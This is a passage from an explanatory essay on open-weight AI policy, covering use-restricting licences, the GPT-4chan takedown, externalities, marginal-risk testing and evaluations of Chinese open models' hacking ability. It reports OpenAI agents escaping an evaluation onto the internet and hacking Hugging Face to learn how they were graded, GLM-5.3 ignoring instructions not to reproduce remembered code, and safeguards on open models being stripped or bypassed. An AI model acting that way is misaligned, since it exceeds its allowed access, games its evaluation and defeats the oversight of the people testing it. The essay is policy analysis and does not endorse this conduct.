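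Little of this work goes back into the original model. Developers do get comments and bug reports, and occasionally more useful research findings. For example, researchers studying "glitch tokens", odd fragments of text that make a model fail in repeatable ways, traced some of the failures to gaps in training, which helped the American institute Ai2 improve its later models. The researchers could check their explanation much more easily on models with published training data, which is an argument for process openness.

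Linåker and colleagues were struck by how rarely developers mentioned safety, apart from copyright and data licensing. The interviews asked about collaboration, motives and coordination, so developers may have had safety practices that they didn't mention. The sample also leans towards successful, well-known projects. Still, a kernel developer asked how the work is organised would find it hard not to mention the people who can reject a patch, so the omission is some evidence that these AI projects may lack a similar role for safety.

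### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Many developers try to use the licence to control what happens after release. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued for licences that let people use and share a model but forbid particular harmful uses. About 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). The best-known family is OpenRAIL, and BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both use licences of this type.

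BigCode's license for StarCoder lets anyone use the model free of charge, except for listed purposes such as generating malware. Anyone who shares the model, or a modified version, must impose the same or similar restrictions on the next user and include a model card at least as good as the original. The terms are meant to carry over to later copies of the weights, much as the GNU General Public License does with copies of Linux.

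Enforcing these terms is harder. A company that breaks the GNU licence usually does so in a product that anyone can buy and examine, whereas someone who writes malware with StarCoder on a private computer leaves little sign of which model they used. Normally, only the party that granted the licence can sue over a breach, so the malware's victims can't. The 2020 proposal acknowledged that many developers are volunteers and that an independent developer would struggle to take a large corporation to court. It suggested that enforcement would be easier for a model offered as an online service, because the provider can cut off a customer, which isn't possible once someone has downloaded the weights. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that developers also lack good ways to find out whether people obey the terms.

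Meta's terms for Llama 3 ban harmful uses. They also protect Meta's business by forbidding the use of the model's output to train other models and requiring "Llama 3" in the name of any fine-tuned version. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes belonging to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an earlier Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company said the army had no authorisation, but it had no way to recall the weights. Within days, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that applying for Llama was impossible from mainland China, though the application process evidently did not stop the military researchers.

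A use restriction can still do some good. Large companies employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, so they will often avoid a use that a licence forbids. The restriction also gives a website grounds for removing a model. It does much less against someone who already intends to break the law.

Meta has since changed its approach. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that the licence was "permissive". In October Meta published the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark Open, but kept its most advanced system, Muse Wonder, closed, as *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported. Withholding the weights, unlike setting licence terms, doesn't rely on users to comply.

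### GPT-4chan and the limits of removal

A hosting website can act when a licence has failed or never existed. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned an open language model on 3.3 million threads from a notoriously racist 4chan message board (Vice, *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'*, 2022). He then let bots running the model post on the same board without telling its users. They posted about 30,000 messages in a few days (Vee, *Automated Trolling*, 2022). Kilcher put the model, GPT-4chan, on the hosting website Hugging Face for anyone to download.

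Critics objected on the model's page, in a thread called *Decision to Post*. One, a doctor and safety researcher, wanted applicants to describe their research and sign an agreement before getting access, as hospitals require for sensitive data. Kilcher asked the critics to name a harm that people couldn't already cause with other free models or a list of swear words. Another commenter answered that the danger was automated abuse on a large scale, and that this model was exceptionally prone to producing abuse.

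Hugging Face's response became stricter in stages. It first left the model up with warnings but switched off the feature that let visitors try it on the page. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought that researchers could learn from the model. The company then rushed out a feature that made people accept conditions before downloading, and soon afterwards blocked downloads altogether. Kilcher opened a thread, *Conditions for availability*, to ask for the model's return. An employee replied that the block was indefinite because no licence or access check could ensure that people used the model only for research.

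By then, one commenter noted, people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times. Others had put copies on the Internet Archive, and Hugging Face could only tell Kilcher not to link to them from its site. The block made GPT-4chan harder to find, which probably kept some casual users away, but anyone determined to get it still could. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release, and the employee wrote that the company should have asked him to delay it.

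## Why releasing a model can harm people outside the community

Any developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies people already have, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan. This matters most when the people at risk aren't the model's users. Someone who loses their savings to a scam email written by a model can't vote against the leader or start a rival version, as an unhappy Debian contributor can, and may never learn which model wrote it. Economists call a cost like this an externality, because it falls on people who took no part in the decision.

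### The controls a developer gives up

A company that runs a model as a service can respond when something goes wrong. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe how publishing the weights removes the usual responses:

- The company can watch for misuse in its customers' requests, but it sees nothing of a model running on someone else's computer.
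- It can check who its customers are and ban those who break the rules, whereas anyone can go on using a downloaded copy.
- It can add a new filter for every customer at once, but people who hold the weights can ignore the new filter and switch off the old one.
- It can withdraw a faulty version of a service, but not a file that people have already copied.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its chat model GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b from people who had already downloaded it. OpenAI published that model's weights later that year, and people were soon downloading them more than three million times a month.

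Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. These refusals are part of the weights, so they come with a downloaded copy, but users can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Only one person needs the skill to do this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that everyone else can download the altered version. The safety group Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.

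Tse and colleagues also stress that a developer can't reverse a release. If it wrongly keeps a model closed, it can still publish the model next month, and the mistake causes a month's delay.

The difference between open and closed models is smaller in practice than in theory. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that safeguards on hosted models fail too, especially where the company lets customers fine-tune them. The hardware that large open models need also allows some control over their use, at least until smaller models become as capable. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Many people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which knows which model it is running and could help the developer monitor its use.

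### Fixing a program and fixing a model

OpenSSL's fix for Heartbleed removed the vulnerability from every server whose administrator installed it. The Log4j fixes spread much more slowly, but they also worked where they were installed.

Models are harder to repair than ordinary software. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, observe that a fix tends to reduce a model's bad behaviour rather than end it. A model's faults can also spread to the products built on it. If a hundred companies use one open model that is easy to trick, all their products may be easy to trick too, and each company has to decide whether to replace the model and test everything again.

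Users also often have less reason to install a safety fix for a model than a security fix for software. An administrator installs a security update because the flaw endangers the administrator's own server. After Heartbleed, Canada's tax agency wanted the hole closed for its own sake, and closing it protected taxpayers too. A safety update to a model often removes an ability. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who uses an image generator to make nude art and would lose that ability by updating. A fraudster has even less reason to update. Software fixes protect outsiders mostly because users want the same repairs that outsiders need, but users often don't want the repairs that would prevent a model's misuse.

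### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights or keep the model closed. Publishing would bring the developer $10 million through new cloud customers and a better reputation. Users would gain $30 million, but outsiders, such as fraud victims, would together lose $60 million on average. Society would be $20 million worse off, but the developer publishes because it would keep its gain and pay for none of the outsiders' losses.

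An average loss of 60 could mean a 90% chance that outsiders lose 10 and a 10% chance that they lose 510. If the developer could recall the weights at the first sign of trouble and limit the larger loss to 60, the average would fall to 15, and society would gain 25 from the release. In this example, the release is a mistake only because nobody can reverse it.

Other changes can also make publishing the right choice:

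| Situation | Developer | Users | Outsiders | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | +10 | +30 | −60 | −20 |
| Criminals already have a similar model | +10 | +30 | −20 | +20 |
| Security teams use the model to protect outsiders | +10 | +30 | −35 | +5 |
| A harmless model that earns good subscription fees | −15 | +30 | −5 | +10 |

In the last row, the developer makes the opposite mistake by keeping the model closed to protect its income, although publishing it would do more good than harm. Commey, who formalizes this argument, considers both mistakes likely. A company may publish too much to undercut a rival's product, or too little to keep its customers dependent.

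Commey writes the developer's payoff as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the developer has to bear. In the table χ is zero. If a liability law raised χ to a fifth, the developer in the starting case would pay 12 to earn 10, so it would keep the weights private. Where criminals already have a similar model, it would pay only 4 and would still publish. Both decisions are right. In the third row, the law would lead to the wrong one. The model there still does 60 of harm, so the developer would pay 12, but it would receive nothing for the 25 that security teams save. It would therefore withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

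The harm depends heavily on what attackers could get anyway. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at a steady rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). A release increases the group's expected ability by that amount. In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so a release would help defenders slightly more. If attackers instead waited five years and defenders eight months, 82% of attackers and 22% of defenders would still have none, and a release would mostly help attackers. Casual criminals, who would never have found a substitute, gain almost the full ability in both cases.

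In the extreme case, a hostile state has already stolen or built an equivalent model. Withholding the model then takes nothing from that state and leaves its targets with fewer tools, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough harm by other people to outweigh that loss.

Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with ordinary, removable safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders the model before the public in 31%, keeping it closed in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions. The share for keeping the model closed rose to 32% when Commey widened the range and fell to 8% when he narrowed it. Nobody has measured most of the inputs. The exercise still shows that removable safeguards can be worth having, because they may put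 off a casual criminal even though they do little to stop an expert.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University made and published a copy to show that the delay was pointless.

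In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether these arguments still work outside software. Publication helps attackers only if they can use what is published and could not have got it otherwise. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing trained weights also gives the model to people who could never have afforded to train it. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many people will work on a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and how hard it is to spread.

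Nearly all of these factors favor publishing a software flaw once its maker has had time to prepare. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually fixes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a discovery about door locks. Many offices and hotels have a master key that opens every door. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing such findings was normal, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

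Much AI misuse exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are harder to fix than software bugs. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's ability to recognise each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Software that detects synthetic voices might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls, it would sometimes flag real callers as fake, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would help misuse more than prevent it in a significant share of AI research, and more often than in computer security. Seger and colleagues tentatively reached a similar view about publishing the weights of highly capable models.

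Both conclusions cover only security. Shevlane and Dafoe say that the scientific and economic benefits of publishing may outweigh a loss of security. Their argument is also weaker for a model that finds flaws in software, because programmers can patch those flaws, though whether defenders do so quickly enough would have to be measured.

### Ten developers and one mistake

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate how, when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides whether it is taken.

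Suppose that n developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if released. All of them are unbiased and want only to do the right thing, but each independently has a probability p of wrongly judging the release to be beneficial. The chance that they all judge correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wrongful release is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1, that chance is 10% with one developer, 41% with five, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty.

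The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because developers read the same research and often run the same tests. If they all relied on one test and always erred together, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10% however many developers there were. A mixture of shared and separate errors is more realistic. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an error that all developers share, and separate errors bring each developer's total to 10%. The chance of at least one wrongful release among ten developers is then about 45%. Correlation thus makes a wrongful release less likely, but when the shared error occurs, all ten developers publish.

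Developers have commercial reasons to think well of their own releases, which raises p. They also face the decision again with every new model, which further increases the risk. But n should count only developers able to release a model with the dangerous ability, and there may be very few of them at any one time.

People who understand the unilateralist's curse can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the estimated benefit should be before anyone acts. Under their assumptions, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should wait until the estimate reaches 0.54 times the typical error, and each of four until it equals the typical error. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, makes the related point that the curse applies to people who ignore their own fallibility, not to everyone who acts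 independently. Developers could also discuss the decision, hold a vote or defer to a law.

One objection is that a lot of progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action on similar grounds. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were perhaps so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. The second reply concedes that the bias can be useful where people are too deferential. Whether the curse is a reason for more control therefore depends on how much already restrains developers, which for open-weight models varies by country and company.

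The same arithmetic counts against badly designed regulation. If ten reviewers can each veto a release, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, they will block about 65% of good releases.

### The marginal-risk test

Harm that would have happened anyway is no reason to withhold a model. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what closed models, web searches and other existing tools already make possible. Their test has six steps, shown here for phishing, in which criminals send emails that pose as a bank or a colleague:

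1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals sent phishing emails long before they had language models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and warnings in the email program.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk in spite of those defences. A filter may stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
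5. Consider how easily people could defend against whatever is new, perhaps with better filters that themselves use AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how cheap the models will become.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. When they tried the test themselves, they found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws but added considerably to the risk from fake sexual images of real people. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024. Commey recounts that by July 2026 an internal OpenAI research model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so this step of the test needs new evidence.

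The idea spread quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a broad consensus that marginal risk was the right way to assess openness. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI applied it before publishing its gpt-oss models, by comparing them with open models that people could already download. OpenAI gave the comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publication.

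The main trouble with the test is that small additions to risk accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% over the models already available. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but fifteen such releases double the risk. A comparison with the world before modern AI would show the doubling. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which comparison they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad policy to judge a developer's open release against that developer's previous one.

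Some companies' policies also let them weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains how one careless company could then lower standards everywhere. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that if companies also count models they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Judging releases against rivals' models also undermines the unilateralist's-curse calculation, because one developer's mistake makes the next release look harmless.

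Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not use the excuse that someone else will publish anyway, and should instead ask which decision the whole field should adopt. That question is sensible for a government or an industry body, which can influence many releases at once. It is harder on a single developer, because holding back one model does not affect the models others have published. A developer deciding whether to release a model should compare it with what is available today, while rule-makers should also track the combined effect of all releases since a fixed date.

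Even a perfect marginal-risk test would not settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out the benefits of release and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Models that software rules still suit

For most models these arguments have little force. A speech recogniser or a model fine-tuned on Polish court judgments is of little use to a criminal, and its mistakes mostly affect the people who chose to use it, who can complain or switch to another model as they would with a poor program. An outdated general model may have dangerous abilities, but publishing it adds almost no risk if anyone can already download a better one. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend simplified testing and self-governance by the community for models well below the frontier. They reserve outside audits and the most intensive testing for open models that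 would exceed the best closed ones.

The analogy also holds for the ordinary software around a model. If the program that runs the weights has a security flaw, its maintainers can patch it and users will want the patch.

Size and age are only rough guides to how dangerous a model is, however. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who showed that narrow AI tools from the drug industry could help design chemical weapons. They also warn that a model that has fallen behind the frontier can still be dangerous, because the frontier keeps moving. An open-weight model a few months behind the best closed one can do far more than the models that worried people in 2023.

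## Cyberattack and cyberdefence with open weights

To break into a computer network, an attacker finds a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its developers never intended, and writes an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The attacker then has to get from the first computer to the one that holds the data. Defenders also search their own programs for vulnerabilities, and they write exploits to see how serious a flaw is. A model that is good at hacking can therefore help either side, and a lot depends on who gets it first and who uses it faster.

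### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is six months, defenders who can use the best closed models have about six months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published an estimate titled *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model attempted 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded the tasks by the human experience they require: 18 suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field.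 Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hacking models even when it was new.

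AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help if the model fails by bad luck, but not if it lacks a skill that one of the steps requires.

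AISI listed several limits to its study:

- It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
- The simulated networks had no defenders and no defensive software, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alerts.
- It had far fewer networks than short tasks, so it treated the network results as weaker evidence.
- A model that stalls may lack hacking skill, or it may just lose its way in a long plan.

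AISI also declined to predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability had jumped sharply in April.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. The next open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, arrived within weeks. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, which the two strongest closed models had done in six and seven of ten.

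### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

Several groups have since tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts how many of 16 abilities the exploit achieves, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes ("arbitrary code execution"). An automatic grader runs each exploit, so a model earns nothing for only describing an attack.

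Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results on 30 October, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). They can be set beside CAISI's July figures, which predate GLM-5.3:

| Model | Weights | US test, July | Japanese test, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | 33% |
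| GLM-5.3 | Open | not yet released | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | 21% |

GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test, and GLM-5.2 on none. Running the whole set cost $679, or about $17 per flaw.

CAISI later tested GLM-5.3 itself, and the model scored about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%. CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each flaw, whereas the Japanese testers made one. The extra attempts make a large difference, because a model that succeeds one time in five will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%).

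Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected defenders in April. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. By the end of August, anyone could download, for free, a model about as good at building exploits as the one Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April.

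*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, but added that defenders could benefit too.

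Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open rivals as unsafe. Its findings about GLM-5.3's cyber ability have independent support, since CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work and the Japanese scores are consistent with that. The claim that Claude resisted the same techniques rests on Anthropic's own testing. CAISI had already found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit when the request looked like ordinary technical work.

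The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on something closer to a whole attack, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines and extracted the target data. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

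How far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models depends on the skill. On exploit building alone, it was less than five months behind Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai advertised a score of 84.5% on another test, CyberGym, higher than that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests. A developer that trains hard for one skill can probably close the gap there first. A regulator who wants to know how long defenders have should therefore ask about particular skills and treat the average as a rough guide.

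### From a test score to a real attack

The Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 was badly flawed. The model scored 0.61 out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2. The logs contained no submissions to the grader for 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers changed three settings that controlled how their software handled the model's reasoning between steps, and the model scored 8.34 when they ran the test again.

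The testers' first figure would have been misleadingly reassuring if they had published it. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because attackers can change a downloaded model's settings, tools and instructions as often as they like. A high score from a grader that runs the exploit is better evidence that the ability exists, at least under the test conditions.

High scores can also be misleading, because all the flaws in ExploitBench are public and a model may have read about the fixes, or even seen exploits for the flaws, during training. Irregular examined this problem using open-source code with deliberately inserted flaws. In roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it reviewed, the model had drawn on a remembered version of the code. A model that remembers the original can spot the changes by comparing the two versions. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly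 reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to.

This kind of memory does not help with a private program that was not in the model's training data. It may still help a criminal, because many victims run old software with known flaws, as the slow spread of the Log4j fixes showed.

A working exploit is also only part of a break-in. Chrome runs V8 inside a sandbox, which is meant to contain the damage if an attacker takes control of V8, but ExploitBench tests V8 alone. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert someone. The three Irregular scenarios completed "at least once" would therefore be a greater concern for a company that doesn't monitor its systems than for one whose staff would have noticed the earlier failures.

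An experiment by Epoch AI came closer to real conditions. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix for its Firefox browser before users receive the update, and during that interval, called the patch gap, anyone can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. The model produced a web page that could read a file from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it and send the file to the attacker. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

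Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, so a beginner with $1,000 couldn't have done the same. But much of that money went into working out the method, which people can share. Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed.

Attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, so the experiment left Firefox somewhat safer. Ament and colleagues didn't claim that open models favour attackers or defenders overall, and their tests couldn't settle that question. The answer depends on how many people attempt such attacks, how they get victims to open the page, and how quickly Mozilla ships fixes.

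### Open models in defence

OpenAI's closed models carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents (models working on their own with software tools) got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

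Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. It first tried leading closed models, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This helped Hugging Face reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company said the work took hours instead of the usual days.

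*When guardrails go wrong* also points out that running the model in-house spared Hugging Face from having to send the logs, which contained stolen credentials, to another company. A closed developer could prevent refusals by giving approved investigators a less restricted model, but they would still have to send the developer their data.

The Hugging Face case shows that strict safeguards on closed models can weaken security, and that withholding GLM-5.2 would have hurt at least one defender. Keeping weights private also didn't prevent the attack, because it came from the company that had them. But one case can't show how common such cases are, and few victims of hacking know as much about AI as Hugging Face does.

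Open models can also help earlier, by finding flaws before anyone exploits them. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems and browsers. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Accounts of their severity differ, which matters to maintainers deciding what to fix first. SC Media reported that 1,097 were of medium to high severity, while Axios described more than 1,000 as critical or high.

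These are the company's own figures, and manual checking can confirm far fewer vulnerabilities than a model reports. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the CyberGym paper, in which people checked 759 AI-produced crashes and confirmed nine new vulnerabilities. Z.ai may have checked its findings before counting them, so the same ratio might not apply. A confirmed flaw still has to be fixed before anyone is safer, and open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Z.ai has offered to scan projects for their maintainers, which will help most if the results come with fixes.

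Closed models can also help defenders find vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and says they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Open weights extend access to people whom no company has selected, such as the maintainer of a small library or a hospital's security team.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that such wide access favours defenders because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can test software before releasing it. Skilled teams of attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to their abilities. Saxe also observes that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming crime.

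Saxe sounds more worried in another essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, which describes criminals who use a model that no company can monitor to run teams of hacking agents, checking on them only occasionally. The two essays are compatible because in both the outcome depends on whether defenders adopt the technology first.

The Firefox experiment shows that when defenders publish a fix, they also show attackers where to look, and a model can now use that information within a day or two. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. A large project can do that, but keeping fixes private sacrifices some of the public review that open-source communities rely on. Faster shipping also does little for people who install updates late.

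A column on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that because the lag is short, governments should stop relying on restriction. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on tightening the security of their own and private systems. The security advice is sound under any policy on open weights. But the column is too quick to conclude that restriction isn't worth attempting because it can't work for ever. A five-month delay is valuable if defenders use it to make repairs, but nearly worthless otherwise.

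### Attacks since the release

On 6 October 2026 Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, objected that the predicted harm had not arrived. Anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. In Blanco's summary, the objection is that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to the model. Even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, Lambert wrote, there would have been more hacking, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He regarded the warnings as a testable prediction and thought events would soon prove it wrong.

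The objection is fair when applied to the most alarming forecasts. If GLM-5.3 had enabled criminals to shut down banks or power grids across a country, people would have noticed, even if nobody could tell which model was used.

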